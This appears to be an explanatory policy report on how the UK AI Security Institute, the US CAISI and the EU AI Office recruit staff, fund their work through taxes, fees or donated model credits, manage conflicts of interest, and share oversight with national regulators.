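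In August 2026 the European Commission named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the adviser. That was about 20 months after the deadline, although he may have accepted the post earlier. In the meantime the office helped produce a code of practice for developers and prepared to enforce the law without the person who was supposed to guide its testing.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also examines its candidates at length. According to its *Careers* page, technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. Checking skill properly takes time in any organisation, but an employer learns more about an engineer from a coding test than from a general multiple-choice test.

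### Nationality, security clearance and location

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Its other staff have to meet the civil service's ordinary nationality rules. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, and every candidate must know two official EU languages. The US government, with some exceptions, reserves civil service jobs for American citizens, which excludes many of the foreign researchers working in American laboratories.

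The Commission also faces pressure to employ people from all 27 member states. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that this was more likely an unstated political wish than a fixed rule. It can still slow an appointment if the best three candidates all come from one country.

Security clearance partly limits AISI's openness to foreigners. British officials usually need someone to have at least two years of recent residence before they can check them for the standard clearances, and at least ten years for the highest. AISI's security engineer post required the middle level, known as SC, and candidates were normally expected to have lived in Britain for five years. A researcher who arrives from Toronto can therefore start work on some tests at once, but may be unable to join a classified one for years.

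A government can't simply drop vetting to fill posts faster, because testers handle unreleased models and sometimes secret information about weapons. It can divide the work so that most staff never need access to the secret information, as AISI does when it exempts some roles from vetting. But the rest of the work still requires people with clearance, who are the hardest to find.

Location further narrows the pool of candidates. Pal said that European experts who stay in Europe often prefer cities with many AI employers, such as London, Paris and Amsterdam, to Brussels. A researcher who moves to one of these cities can change jobs without moving again, and a partner who works in technology may find work there too. AISI has its main office in London and lets some staff work in government offices in other British cities.

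### Short contracts and job insecurity

The AI Office's new recruits will get one-year contracts, which the office can extend to a total of six years. Even if all 40 recruits stayed for six years, the office would eventually have to replace six or seven of them every year. If they stayed for three years on average, it would have to replace about 13 a year, using the same slow procedure.

Short contracts suit some people. A researcher on leave from a university may want only two years in government, and new arrivals from industry bring recent knowledge. But a case against a large company can take years, and officials who leave halfway through take their understanding of it with them.

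The Commission warns candidates that it may postpone, change or cancel the recruitment because the posts depend on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget from 2028. People with secure jobs therefore have to decide whether to apply for posts that may never be created.

In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed thousands of US federal employees who were still on probation, the period after hiring when staff have fewer legal protections. New institutes are especially exposed to such cuts because many of their staff are recent recruits. The dismissals gave later candidates reason to doubt that a federal job was safer than one at a start-up, though it is hard to know how many stayed away as a result.

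Limits on outside interests add a financial cost. The AI Office applies conflict-of-interest rules to its new posts. In the United States, it can be a crime for a federal employee to work on a matter that affects a company whose shares they own, unless an exemption or waiver applies. An engineer joining from an AI company may have to sell her shares or stay out of any work on that company. She may be unable to sell while the company is private, and if she stays out of the work, the government loses her help with the models she knows best.

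### Access to models and computing power

Researchers also care about their tools. At a frontier company, they can use models nobody outside has seen and far more computing power than any government team has. A scientist who leaves may worry about falling behind within a year.

AISI tries to address this worry in its adverts by promising early access to models from several developers and "ample compute". It also offers work with national security experts and the freedom to do research without having to make a product, which companies often can't offer. A testing institute may be a better place than a company for someone who wants to compare rival developers' models, since companies rarely let competitors' staff examine their unreleased work.

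AISI can't guarantee the early access to models that it advertises. When Anthropic reportedly withheld a model in September, researchers who had joined partly to test such models lost some of their reason for coming. The AI Office has a legal right to examine models on the European market, which should help it attract recruits if it starts to use that right.

### How each government gets round its own rules

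The technical allowance, the UK's main exception, lets AISI offer much more than the civil service's base salaries without changing them. The institute says its technical jobs fall outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff because they require deep expertise in frontier AI. It also takes people on secondment, borrowing them temporarily from other employers.

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that the government had freed the institute from much government bureaucracy so that it could act like a start-up. In less than three months, it had hired people with a combined 50 years of technical experience at frontier laboratories, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

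AISI pays more than the AI Office and grew faster, but it also started earlier, hires foreigners, and has its main office in a city that AI researchers like. Another difference, Uuk suggested, is that many of its staff can concentrate on advanced models without the duties of a regulator. Because AISI had all these advantages at once, we can't tell from this comparison how much the pay contributed. The EU could copy some of these advantages without raising salaries, for example by testing candidates sooner.

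American agencies also have several exceptions to the usual hiring and pay rules. Direct-hire authority lets them skip rating and ranking applicants when candidates are scarce, and the government's personnel office extended it to several AI-related occupations at the end of 2023. For a small number of posts that need exceptional expertise, an agency can ask permission to pay up to a cabinet secretary's salary, which was $250,600 in 2025, only about a quarter of a $1 million package.

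The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations. Borrowed staff can keep their old job and often their old salary. The scheme doesn't cover commercial companies, so CAISI could borrow a professor of machine learning but not an OpenAI engineer.

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to give the centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill includes a special category of "critical technical experts" and would limit how many the centre could hire. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew it, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear.

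Congress often limits how many people an agency can hire on special terms, because an unlimited exception can spread until ordinary staff resent it and the normal rules have little effect. But a limit set in law is slow to change. If the centre needed 20 more experts after a sudden advance in biological design, it would have to wait for Congress or do without them. Lawmakers could instead let the commerce secretary raise the limit, provided the secretary explains each increase.

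The EU can hire contract staff without the long competitions it uses to choose permanent officials, although applicants still face the general test and the nationality rule. The Commission can also get advice from people it doesn't employ full time, including the 60 independent experts on its scientific panel. Such experts can help judge a difficult result, but they have other jobs and can't run tests every day.

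### How many people the three bodies have

According to the German MEP Axel Voss, the AI Office had about 85 staff at the end of 2024, only around 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act. The office had more than 125 staff by autumn 2025. In July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

Most of the 145 don't supervise developers of frontier models. The official counted 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people when the new powers began. Other counts of the safety team go up to just over 40, probably because they come from different months or include different kinds of staff. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the team has a technical background,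 often in cybersecurity, Agence Europe reported.

In an open letter, eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to raise the number of staff to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended the same minimum for staff who supervise general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reported. Voss had wanted more than 200 people working on the rules by 2025.

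To go from 36 people supervising frontier models to 160 by the end of 2030, the office would have to add about 30 a year, on top of replacing everyone who left. The whole office has recently grown by a little under 40 people a year, so it could meet the target without faster hiring, but only if most of the new posts go to supervising frontier models.

The Commission has proposed 38 more employees for enforcement. In July, Fortune described the expansion as already under way, but Soares pointed out that it depended on the 2027 budget. The 38 posts are probably much the same as the 40 or so in the summer's call for applications, so adding the two numbers would count most of the posts twice. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* mentions a plan for 53 extra staff, some of whom would run a "sandbox", a scheme for companies to try out products under supervision.

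Whether 36 evaluators are too few depends on what the office expects them to do. They could probably test the leading models from a handful of companies, particularly with help from contractors. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French organisation that studies AI risk, told Soares that the office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. AI Founders predicted that the office would mostly respond to complaints instead of checking companies systematically.

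But investigating incidents can quickly occupy much of a small team. If the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic each took six of the 36 staff, a third of the unit would be unavailable to test new models. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, say that occasional checks don't work well for agents, which can change their behaviour over a long series of actions. They think overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise, which governments are struggling to provide. *The New York Times*, whose reporting Uuk summarised, found that shortages of staff and money had already held back enforcement.

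AISI is much larger than the AI Office's safety team. It had more than 150 staff at the end of 2024, by Voss's count, and told Transformer that it had around 250 in August 2025. About 90 of those were technical staff, more than twice the safety team's total headcount a year later. AISI describes itself as the largest team in the world devoted to understanding the risks of advanced AI.

CAISI's headcount is harder to pin down, but its budget allows a rough estimate. Congress set a maximum of $10 million for the centre in the 2026 financial year. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office expenses, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. NIST may add staff from its other budgets, but the centre is still unlikely to be close to AISI's size.

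### Movement between companies and government

People who move from an AI lab to government bring knowledge that is hard to get any other way. They know how a company decides a model is ready, which tests its staff take seriously, and where it might record an unfavorable result. As officials, they can ask for a particular file instead of "all relevant documents".

The British and American AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office have all recruited from AI companies. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, was the American institute's first head of AI safety. Simon Möller joined the AI Office's safety unit from Google.

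Movement of staff between AI companies and regulators can also weaken oversight. A tester who still owns shares in a company gains if its model gets a good report. A tester who hopes to work there next year may soften a criticism without noticing. Even a tester with no financial or career interest may share former colleagues' assumptions about which dangers are realistic, which is harder to address with ethics rules.

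Dickinson cites the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it "designed and operated primarily" for their own benefit. Stigler was writing about regulators with power over prices and competition, which AISI lacks. But a favourable report from a testing institute can still help a company by reassuring customers and ministers. An official's sympathy would help a company much more at the AI Office, which is a regulator.

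Simple rules can reduce conflicts of interest, but they also make it harder to staff the work. If ten members of a 40-person team came from the same company and had to stay out of its cases for two years, the government would lose a quarter of the team whenever that company released a model during that time. A ban on returning to industry would remove the incentive to favor a possible future employer, but it would also deter people who expect to spend only a few years in government.

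A sensible compromise would set strict rules on shares, because a financial interest is easy to identify and affects every decision about the company. The rules on former employees could be more flexible, letting them explain how the company works while someone else writes the conclusion. Recruiting from several companies, universities and the security services would also help, since people from different backgrounds are less likely to share the same loyalties. AISI did some of this when it chose Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as its interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported the appointment.

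Public bodies also recruit from one another. Transformer reported that Friederike Grosse-Holz went from Britain's AISI to the EU's AI Office, and that at least two people moved in the other direction in 2025. Such moves spread good methods and create few conflicts of interest, but they don't increase the number of experts working for governments, so European oversight as a whole gains very little if Britain hires staff from the AI Office by paying more.

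### Why people join and how long they stay

Geoffrey Irving had worked on AI for ten years before he joined AISI, his first government job. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explained that he thought coordination was important and that too few people worked on it. After stepping down as AISI's chief scientist, he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that research there led to policy unusually directly. He also valued the access to senior officials who wanted to understand AI.

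His account is believable, partly because a man with his record could have earned far more elsewhere. But he also used the article to invite applications, so he had a reason to stress the job's attractions. People who rejected an offer from AISI, or left unhappy, would describe it differently. Governments could survey them to learn more about whether money, delay or something else had put them off.

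Several of AISI's early leaders have left or reduced their roles. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, is no longer a research director. Oliver Ilott handed over to Beaumont, and by November 2026 two other people were running the institute.

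Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and prime minister's adviser at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay on as vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Irving has also stayed on as an adviser. These roles keep some of a leader's knowledge available, but an adviser can't manage a team through a difficult month of testing.

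These departures can't show whether AISI has a retention problem. Newspapers report when a well-known founder leaves but not when an engineer stays, and founders often leave new organisations anyway. To measure retention, AISI would have to track everyone it hired in a given year and publish how many remained after one, two and three years, counting technical staff separately.

How long technical staff stay makes a large difference to the cost of running the institute. With 90 technical staff who stay two years on average, AISI has to hire about 45 people a year to keep its size. If they stay four years, it needs only 22 or 23, and more of the team will have seen the previous generation of models. An extra year from someone who already knows the work may be worth more than a new recruit's first year, much of which is spent learning it.

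## What oversight costs and who pays

A testing body has to pay every year for salaries, computing power, contractors and secure equipment. Governments announce these budgets in different currencies and over different periods, so a large headline figure may be a modest sum per year.

### Annual budgets compared

CAISI, the main civilian AI testing institute in the United States, has a budget of $10 million a year. ABC News put that at about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, AISI, which implies about $80 million for AISI, or £59 million at $1.35 to the pound. AISI has described its own funding as £66 million a year, about $89 million, which would make CAISI's budget closer to one-ninth of AISI's. CAISI has much less money than AISI even though most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States.

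The two budgets cover slightly different things. AISI gives grants to outside researchers as well as running tests. CAISI can call on AI researchers, biologists and security specialists elsewhere in NIST. The National Security Agency also tests models, and its spending is secret. These differences narrow the gap by an unknown amount, but they probably don't close it.

The AI Office's cost is harder to determine because the European Commission pays its staff from general administrative funds. If each of the 145 staff cost €120,000 a year including overheads, the total would be about €17 million a year. The 38 people in the safety team would account for less than €5 million of that.

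### The extra £120 million for AISI

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI, before the taskforce had tested anything.

In October 2026 the UK government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives a total but no period for this money, although it lists "£10 million per year" for studying how AI will change jobs. Over three years, the new money would add £40 million a year to AISI's £66 million, an increase of about 60%. Over five years, it would add £24 million a year, or about 36%. Both estimates assume that the existing £66 million continues.

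Larger published figures cover much more than AISI. The Prime Minister's Office said that the Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The security projects that the Treasury listed in October total £415 million, of which 29% is for AISI and most of the rest is for biosecurity and cyber defence.

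### How money reaches the American centre

The US Congress normally uses two kinds of law to fund a programme. An authorisation sets up the programme and permits Congress to give it money, often up to a stated amount. An appropriation provides the money.

Two bills show the difference between authorizing money and appropriating it. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the centre a basis in law, with $20 million "authorized to be appropriated" for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. That clause alone would not allow officials to spend any money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), the yearly spending bill that covers the Commerce Department, opens with the words "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury". Once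 such a bill becomes law, the department can sign contracts and pay salaries.

Different committees write the two kinds of law. The science committee can authorise $20 million for the centre, and the appropriations committees can give it $5 million or nothing. They can also fund a body that has no statute of its own, as they did when they gave the centre its 2026 money.

Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that on expanding the work through the centre, according to the explanatory statement for the 2026 act quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. President Trump signed the act on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2025 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). A manager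 who wanted to hire people with the new money had a little over eight months of the year left.

Obernolte, the sponsor of the House bill, called its $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's many duties and proposed $100 million a year, Roll Call reported. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but wanted to settle it later to avoid endangering the bill.

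The bill authorises money for six fiscal years, but the whole section expires five years after it becomes law, which would further reduce the bill's value. If the president signed it in March 2027, the centre would lose its legal basis in March 2032, halfway through the last fiscal year of authorised funding.

The Trump administration had already asked for more than the committee approved. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests an extra $16 million for the centre, which would raise its budget from $11 million to $27 million. (Congress put the existing budget at $10 million.) Of the increase, $11 million would fund rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million would fund research and published evaluations of frontier models.

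| Yearly amount | What it is | Can the centre spend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Yes |
| $27 million | Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | Only if Congress appropriates it |
| $20 million | House bill's authorisation for 2027–2032 | Only if Congress appropriates it |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | No |

The centre's share for 2027 was still undecided in mid-November. The House Appropriations Committee passed its spending bill in May by 32 votes to 28, according to its announcement, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The science committee's vote on the centre had been unanimous, which suggests that legislators agree much more easily on whether a programme should exist than on its budget. The House bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million,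 excluding projects that individual members request for their districts. That is $119 million less than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*.

The Senate's appropriators released their version on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Their summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and has no separate line for the centre. Neither chamber's total for NIST shows what the centre would get, because Congress usually divides such totals in the explanatory documents, as it did in 2026.

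When a fiscal year starts without a full spending act, Congress can pass a stopgap. Senate appropriators had drafted one, the *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), by 2 August. The House later sent the president a bill that, according to the House Appropriations Committee, averted a shutdown in October. Stopgaps usually hold agencies to about the previous year's rate of spending and forbid new projects. While a stopgap is in force, the centre can't count on the extra $16 million, regardless of how many members of Congress support it.

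### What $10 million buys

Suppose the centre spends a third of its $10 million on computing power and contracts, and each employee costs $300,000 a year in pay, benefits, office space and security. The remaining $6.7 million would employ 22 people, who would have to cover cyber-attacks, biology, chemistry, foreign models and technical standards, as well as management.

Computing could take much more than a third of the centre's budget. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. If 20 of the centre's 22 employees used AI at the same rate for 250 working days, they would spend $12 million a year, more than the centre's whole budget.

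AI agents can increasingly help with the expensive parts of testing, which are writing new tasks, reading thousands of records and drawing out a model's full ability. A team that can't afford the agents will do this work more slowly than the company it is testing. Still, a testing institute may not need to work like OpenAI, which doesn't pay list prices for its own models and whose researchers may use AI for work that testers never do. Some tests also cost little. Ten runs of a simulated attack cost AISI about $850.

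The next table applies the same assumptions to the larger budgets. Two-thirds of each budget pays for staff, and the last column shows how many people could use AI at OpenAI's median rate if the other third were spent entirely on AI.

| Yearly budget | Staff at $300,000 each | Staff using $2,400 of AI a day |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 22 | 5 |
| $20 million | 44 | 11 |
| $27 million | 60 | 15 |
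| $100 million | 222 | 55 |

NIST itself plans to spend an even smaller share of the money on staff. The extra $16 million would pay for 34 new posts, including AI evaluators, research engineers and two senior specialists in hacking, at salaries of up to $169,279. NIST assumes that the posts will be vacant for an average of a quarter of the first year while it recruits, so it budgets for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. Their pay and benefits come to about $5.1 million, or roughly $203,000 each. The other $11 million would go mainly on research contracts, outside services, communications and equipment. If the centre divided its current $10 million the same way, it could employ only about 15 people.

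With a $16 million increase, NIST expects to publish eight testing and evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027, compared with four without it. By 2029 it expects twelve reports rather than five. Dividing the increase by the four extra reports in 2027 gives $4 million each, but that overstates the cost of a report, because the same staff would also do classified work, research and preparation for later years. The number of reports is also a poor measure of oversight, because a centre could meet its target with shallow reports on models that are easy to test, while one that spent six months on the most important model could miss it.

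### The case against larger budgets

Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, doesn't know whether the centre needs $20 million or $100 million, so Congress has little basis for choosing the larger sum. Congress can't rely on the centre's own requests to settle the question either, because a testing body can nearly always think of another test.

Congress could start from the work it wants done. Suppose it wanted twelve models a year tested in three fields, and testing one model in one field took $250,000 of computing and outside help. The tests would cost $9 million a year. If each field also needed ten specialists at $300,000 each, staff would cost another $9 million, for a total of $18 million before management, secure buildings or tests of how people perform with a model's help. These figures are all assumptions, but lawmakers could ask the centre for real ones. They could then debate how many models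 and dangers to cover, which they are equipped to decide.

Critics also worry about duplication. NIST's laboratories already work on AI standards, the National Security Agency judges which models are capable enough at hacking to be dangerous, and AISI tests many of the same models in London. The House bill would order the centre's director to prevent "unnecessary duplication" with NIST's other AI work. Two teams waste money if they build the same test environment, but separate tests of the same model may not be wasteful, since the teams can catch each other's mistakes and one can carry on when the other has to stop, as AISI did this year.

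A third objection, which NIST's accounts support, is that governments may be unable to spend the money. In fiscal 2025 NIST's AI programme, which includes the centre, had $51 million in new money and committed $38.2 million, about three-quarters. It had 81 posts and the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. More money would not obviously have produced more testing that year.

The dismissals of new federal recruits made 2025 an unusual year, and the unspent money was not necessarily lost. NIST planned to commit $70 million to AI in 2026, although Congress had appropriated only $56 million, which suggests that it carried much of the difference forward. These figures are a stronger reason to raise budgets over several years and let agencies keep what they don't spend than to keep budgets small, because a centre that can promise only one year's salary will find it harder to recruit the people it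 lacks.

Money for AI testing can also come at the expense of related work. In the same request, the administration proposed cutting NIST's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million. Much of the cut comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had requested, but the rest of the budget would still fall by about 28%. The biotechnology programme would lose $20.4 million and the cybersecurity and privacy programme $4.5 million. Both would keep their posts but have less money for contracts, grants and equipment. AI testers need help from these fields, so the cuts might offset part of the centre's gain.

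Both advocacy groups and companies have called for more funding. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) organised a letter asking House appropriators to raise the budgets of NIST and the centre above their 2026 levels. The signatories include safety groups, universities, the software company Workday and a software trade association. They argued mainly that trusted measurement would help American companies compete. ABC News reported that OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money.

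A company that asks for a better-funded testing body may sincerely want one, and may also prefer a voluntary federal institute to binding state rules. Congress cannot work out how large the budget should be from either motive.

### Taxes and fees

General taxation pays for AISI, CAISI and the AI Office. That is reasonable, since nearly everyone benefits if a test prevents a serious attack. It also keeps the testers financially independent of the companies they test. But they must compete with schools and hospitals for money every year, and a government that loses interest in AI can stop paying.

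A fee would move the cost of oversight to the companies whose products require it. If six developers shared a $100 million annual budget equally, each would pay about $16.7 million a year. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is less than 0.1% of revenue.

American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992. In fiscal 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was $4.68 million. Fees now cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. Before 1992, decisions on new drugs often took more than two years. The FDA used the fees to hire more reviewers, and it now aims to decide most standard applications within ten months of accepting them. Faster decisions help the companies, which lose sales with each month of delay.

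In return for paying fees, the drug industry gained influence over how the FDA works. Every five years, companies negotiate with the agency over the fees and its performance targets, including deadlines for reviewing drugs. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. An AI tester that had promised a decision in 30 days could feel the same pressure as its deadline approached.

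The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the industry it licenses. It charges more than $5 million a year for each operating power reactor, and bills companies about $300 for each hour its staff spend on their applications. Hourly billing matches the fee to the work, but an applicant can't know the final price in advance. This uncertainty is hardest on new companies that have nothing to sell yet. In 2024, Congress ordered a lower hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors.

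Both agencies can collect fees because companies need their permission to operate. CAISI and AISI have no such power. If either started charging for voluntary tests, companies would have a reason to decline them, and the most reluctant company would save the most. A fee would therefore need a law requiring developers to pay whether or not they agreed to a test.

The AI industry has few companies to share the cost of oversight. More than 90 operating reactors in the US share the cost of their regulator, so if one closes, the others' fees barely rise. If six AI developers split the cost equally and one left, the remaining five would each pay 20% more. Dividing the cost by revenue would be fairer to small developers, but the largest company might then provide half the tester's income, which could give it influence over the tester.

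An American agency that charges fees needs explicit permission from Congress to keep them, because federal law normally requires officials to hand any money they collect to the Treasury. The Senate's 2027 bill would let the International Trade Administration keep and use $12 million in fees out of a budget of $590 million.

Other agencies cover their whole budgets with fees. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) lists $4.956 billion for the Patent Office in 2026 and the same amount in fees. Fees also cover the $310 million budget of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which reviews mergers. For 2027 the administration requested $244.8 million for the division, a 21% cut, even though fees would again cover the full amount.

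The EU charges large online platforms for supervision under the Digital Services Act, its law on online content. The fee can't exceed 0.05% of a platform's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. This would be a serious weakness in a fee for AI developers, who can lose money for years while building some of the most capable models. Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission had calculated their fees, and in 2025 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour because the Commission had set out the method in the wrong kind of legal act. The AI Act has no equivalent fee for developers of general-purpose models.

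New York may provide the first test of fees for frontier AI. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, puts an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, and the amended act appears to charge large frontier developers the same way. It will take a year or two to learn how much developers pay and whether the office can use the money to hire staff.

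A mix of taxes and fees would probably work best for a body with legal powers. Developers could pay for routine testing of their own models through a charge fixed by law, while taxpayers funded research, investigations and the testing of foreign models. A useful safeguard comes from drug regulation, where the FDA may collect drug fees only if Congress keeps its own spending on the agency above a set level. This makes it harder for lawmakers to replace public money with industry money. Taxes remain the better choice for a purely voluntary institute.

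### Gifts in kind

Companies can also provide a public body with goods and services, such as computing power, staff on loan or free use of their models. The largest recent example in Britain is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Treasury announced in October alongside the money for AISI. The lab is separate from AISI and will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats.

The government is putting £100 million into the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of their AI systems). Companies may supply as much as two-thirds of the lab's resources. At OpenAI's median of $2,400 a day per researcher, the full £200 million in credits would pay for about 450 researchers' use of AI for a year. The lab could do far more with the credits than with public money alone. The Treasury presented them as a vote of confidence in the UK.

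The credits are worth less to the lab than £200 million in cash would be, because it can't use them to pay a biologist or buy a sequencing machine, and presumably each company's credits work only on its own models. They may also cost the donors much less than their face value. If running the models costs a company half the list price, it can give £100 million in credits for £50 million.

Scientists could slowly come to depend on the donors' models as they write software around them, learn their quirks and check results against them. Changing supplier later would mean repeating some of that work. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the same announcement, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." The lab's main gift comes from two American companies, though it also has partnerships with London-based Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research.

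The gift could affect AISI as well, even though none of the credits go to it. Ministers oversee both bodies, so if AISI found a serious fault in an OpenAI or Anthropic model, they would know that the same company was supporting a prominent national laboratory. Nobody has shown that the credits have influenced a decision, and ministers may well ignore them. But a compulsory fee leaves the government more independent in this respect, because a company can choose not to renew a gift but can't legally withhold a fee over a report it dislikes.

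Letting testers use a model for free raises less concern, because they need that particular model and cannot get it from anyone else. A law could require developers to provide a reasonable amount of this access at their own expense, rather than leaving it to their goodwill.

For other gifts, the government could publish the terms, including when the credits expire and whether the donors can see what the scientists do with them. It could also test rival models regularly so that the lab can switch. Above all, it needs a plan for when the credits run out. If the lab used £200 million in credits evenly over five years, it would then need £40 million a year to continue the same work at the same prices.

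## Sharing the work with other regulators, contractors and governments

A testing body with a few dozen specialists can't inspect every hospital's diagnostic software, write every chemistry test and follow every new model. It can leave some of this work to existing regulators, pay outside organisations to do it, share it with other governments or give it to AI. Any of these can save staff time, but someone in government still has to be able to tell whether the work is good.

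### Existing regulators in the UK

In February 2024 the British government promised £10 million to help existing regulators build AI skills and tools, and asked the most important ones to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. If twelve regulators had shared the money equally, each would have received about £830,000, enough to employ eight specialists for a year at £100,000 each. The government had announced ten times as much for the taskforce that became AISI.

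That May, the House of Commons science committee called the sum "clearly insufficient" in its report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. A single grant is also an awkward way to build expertise, because a regulator can't safely use it to fund permanent jobs, though it can pay for training or software. In January 2025 the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, written by Matt Clifford, still recommended paying regulators to expand their AI capabilities and warned that some of the gaps were urgent.

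Ministers have since given more priority to approving new products quickly. They created a Regulatory Innovation Office in October 2024, and a year later they proposed an "AI Growth Lab" in which companies could test products under relaxed rules. This gives regulators more technical work, because officials have to know how an AI product might fail to decide which rules to relax for it.

Existing regulators know things that a testing institute doesn't. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to summarise patients' records, and the developer updates the underlying model every two months. The medicines regulator knows which mistakes would harm patients, but it would have to test every product built on the model six times a year to find out whether the updates had made those mistakes more common. A central institute could write the testing software once, while the medicines regulator supplied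 the medical cases and decided what error rate was acceptable.

Regulators can also pool their work. Britain's data protection, competition, communications and finance regulators cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and in 2024 they opened a trial service that gave companies a joint answer to questions involving several of them. This protects companies from conflicting advice, but it doesn't supply a skill, such as model testing, if none of the regulators has it.

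### National authorities under the AI Act

The EU also divides the work between the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise most AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that each member state must name at least two bodies. The market surveillance authority checks products already on sale and can demand documents and impose fines. The notifying authority approves the organisations that certify some high-risk systems before they go on sale.

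Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name both. The Commission's March 2026 list of eight national contact points is an imperfect measure of how many did. Three of the eight were still awaiting final adoption at national level, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The list also had no entry for Denmark, Finland or Hungary, although the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, reports that national measures had already appointed authorities there.

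As of 17 June 2026, the institute counted nine member states that had named both kinds of authority. Another twelve had named one, made an announcement or proposed a law. The other six, including Austria, Belgium and Greece, had named neither.

Even nine may be too high, because the institute's count includes Denmark. In August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet appointed its national supervisor and that Danes had no way to complain. The Danish law may not have covered the rules on chatbots and manipulated images that took effect that month.

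The Act also requires national authorities to have adequate staff, money and equipment, and providing these takes longer than naming the authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues found that member states were still deciding how large their authorities would be. They report that a German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for the national body.

Cyprus gave all its AI oversight to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided the work among about 15 existing bodies (Euronews, 2025). The Irish system lets officials who know a product's field oversee it. But if each body hired two AI specialists, Ireland would employ about 30 and no body would have a full team. Ireland also planned a central AI office, whose specialists could help all the bodies.

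National officials will have to make hard decisions about which rules apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not clearly place nearly 40% in one of the Act's risk categories. If national authorities settle the doubtful cases separately, the same product might face strict duties in one country and almost none in another.

Weak national authorities can also hold back the AI Office. The Commission can fine a company but can't use physical force, so it would need help from national authorities if a company refused to let Commission officials into a building.

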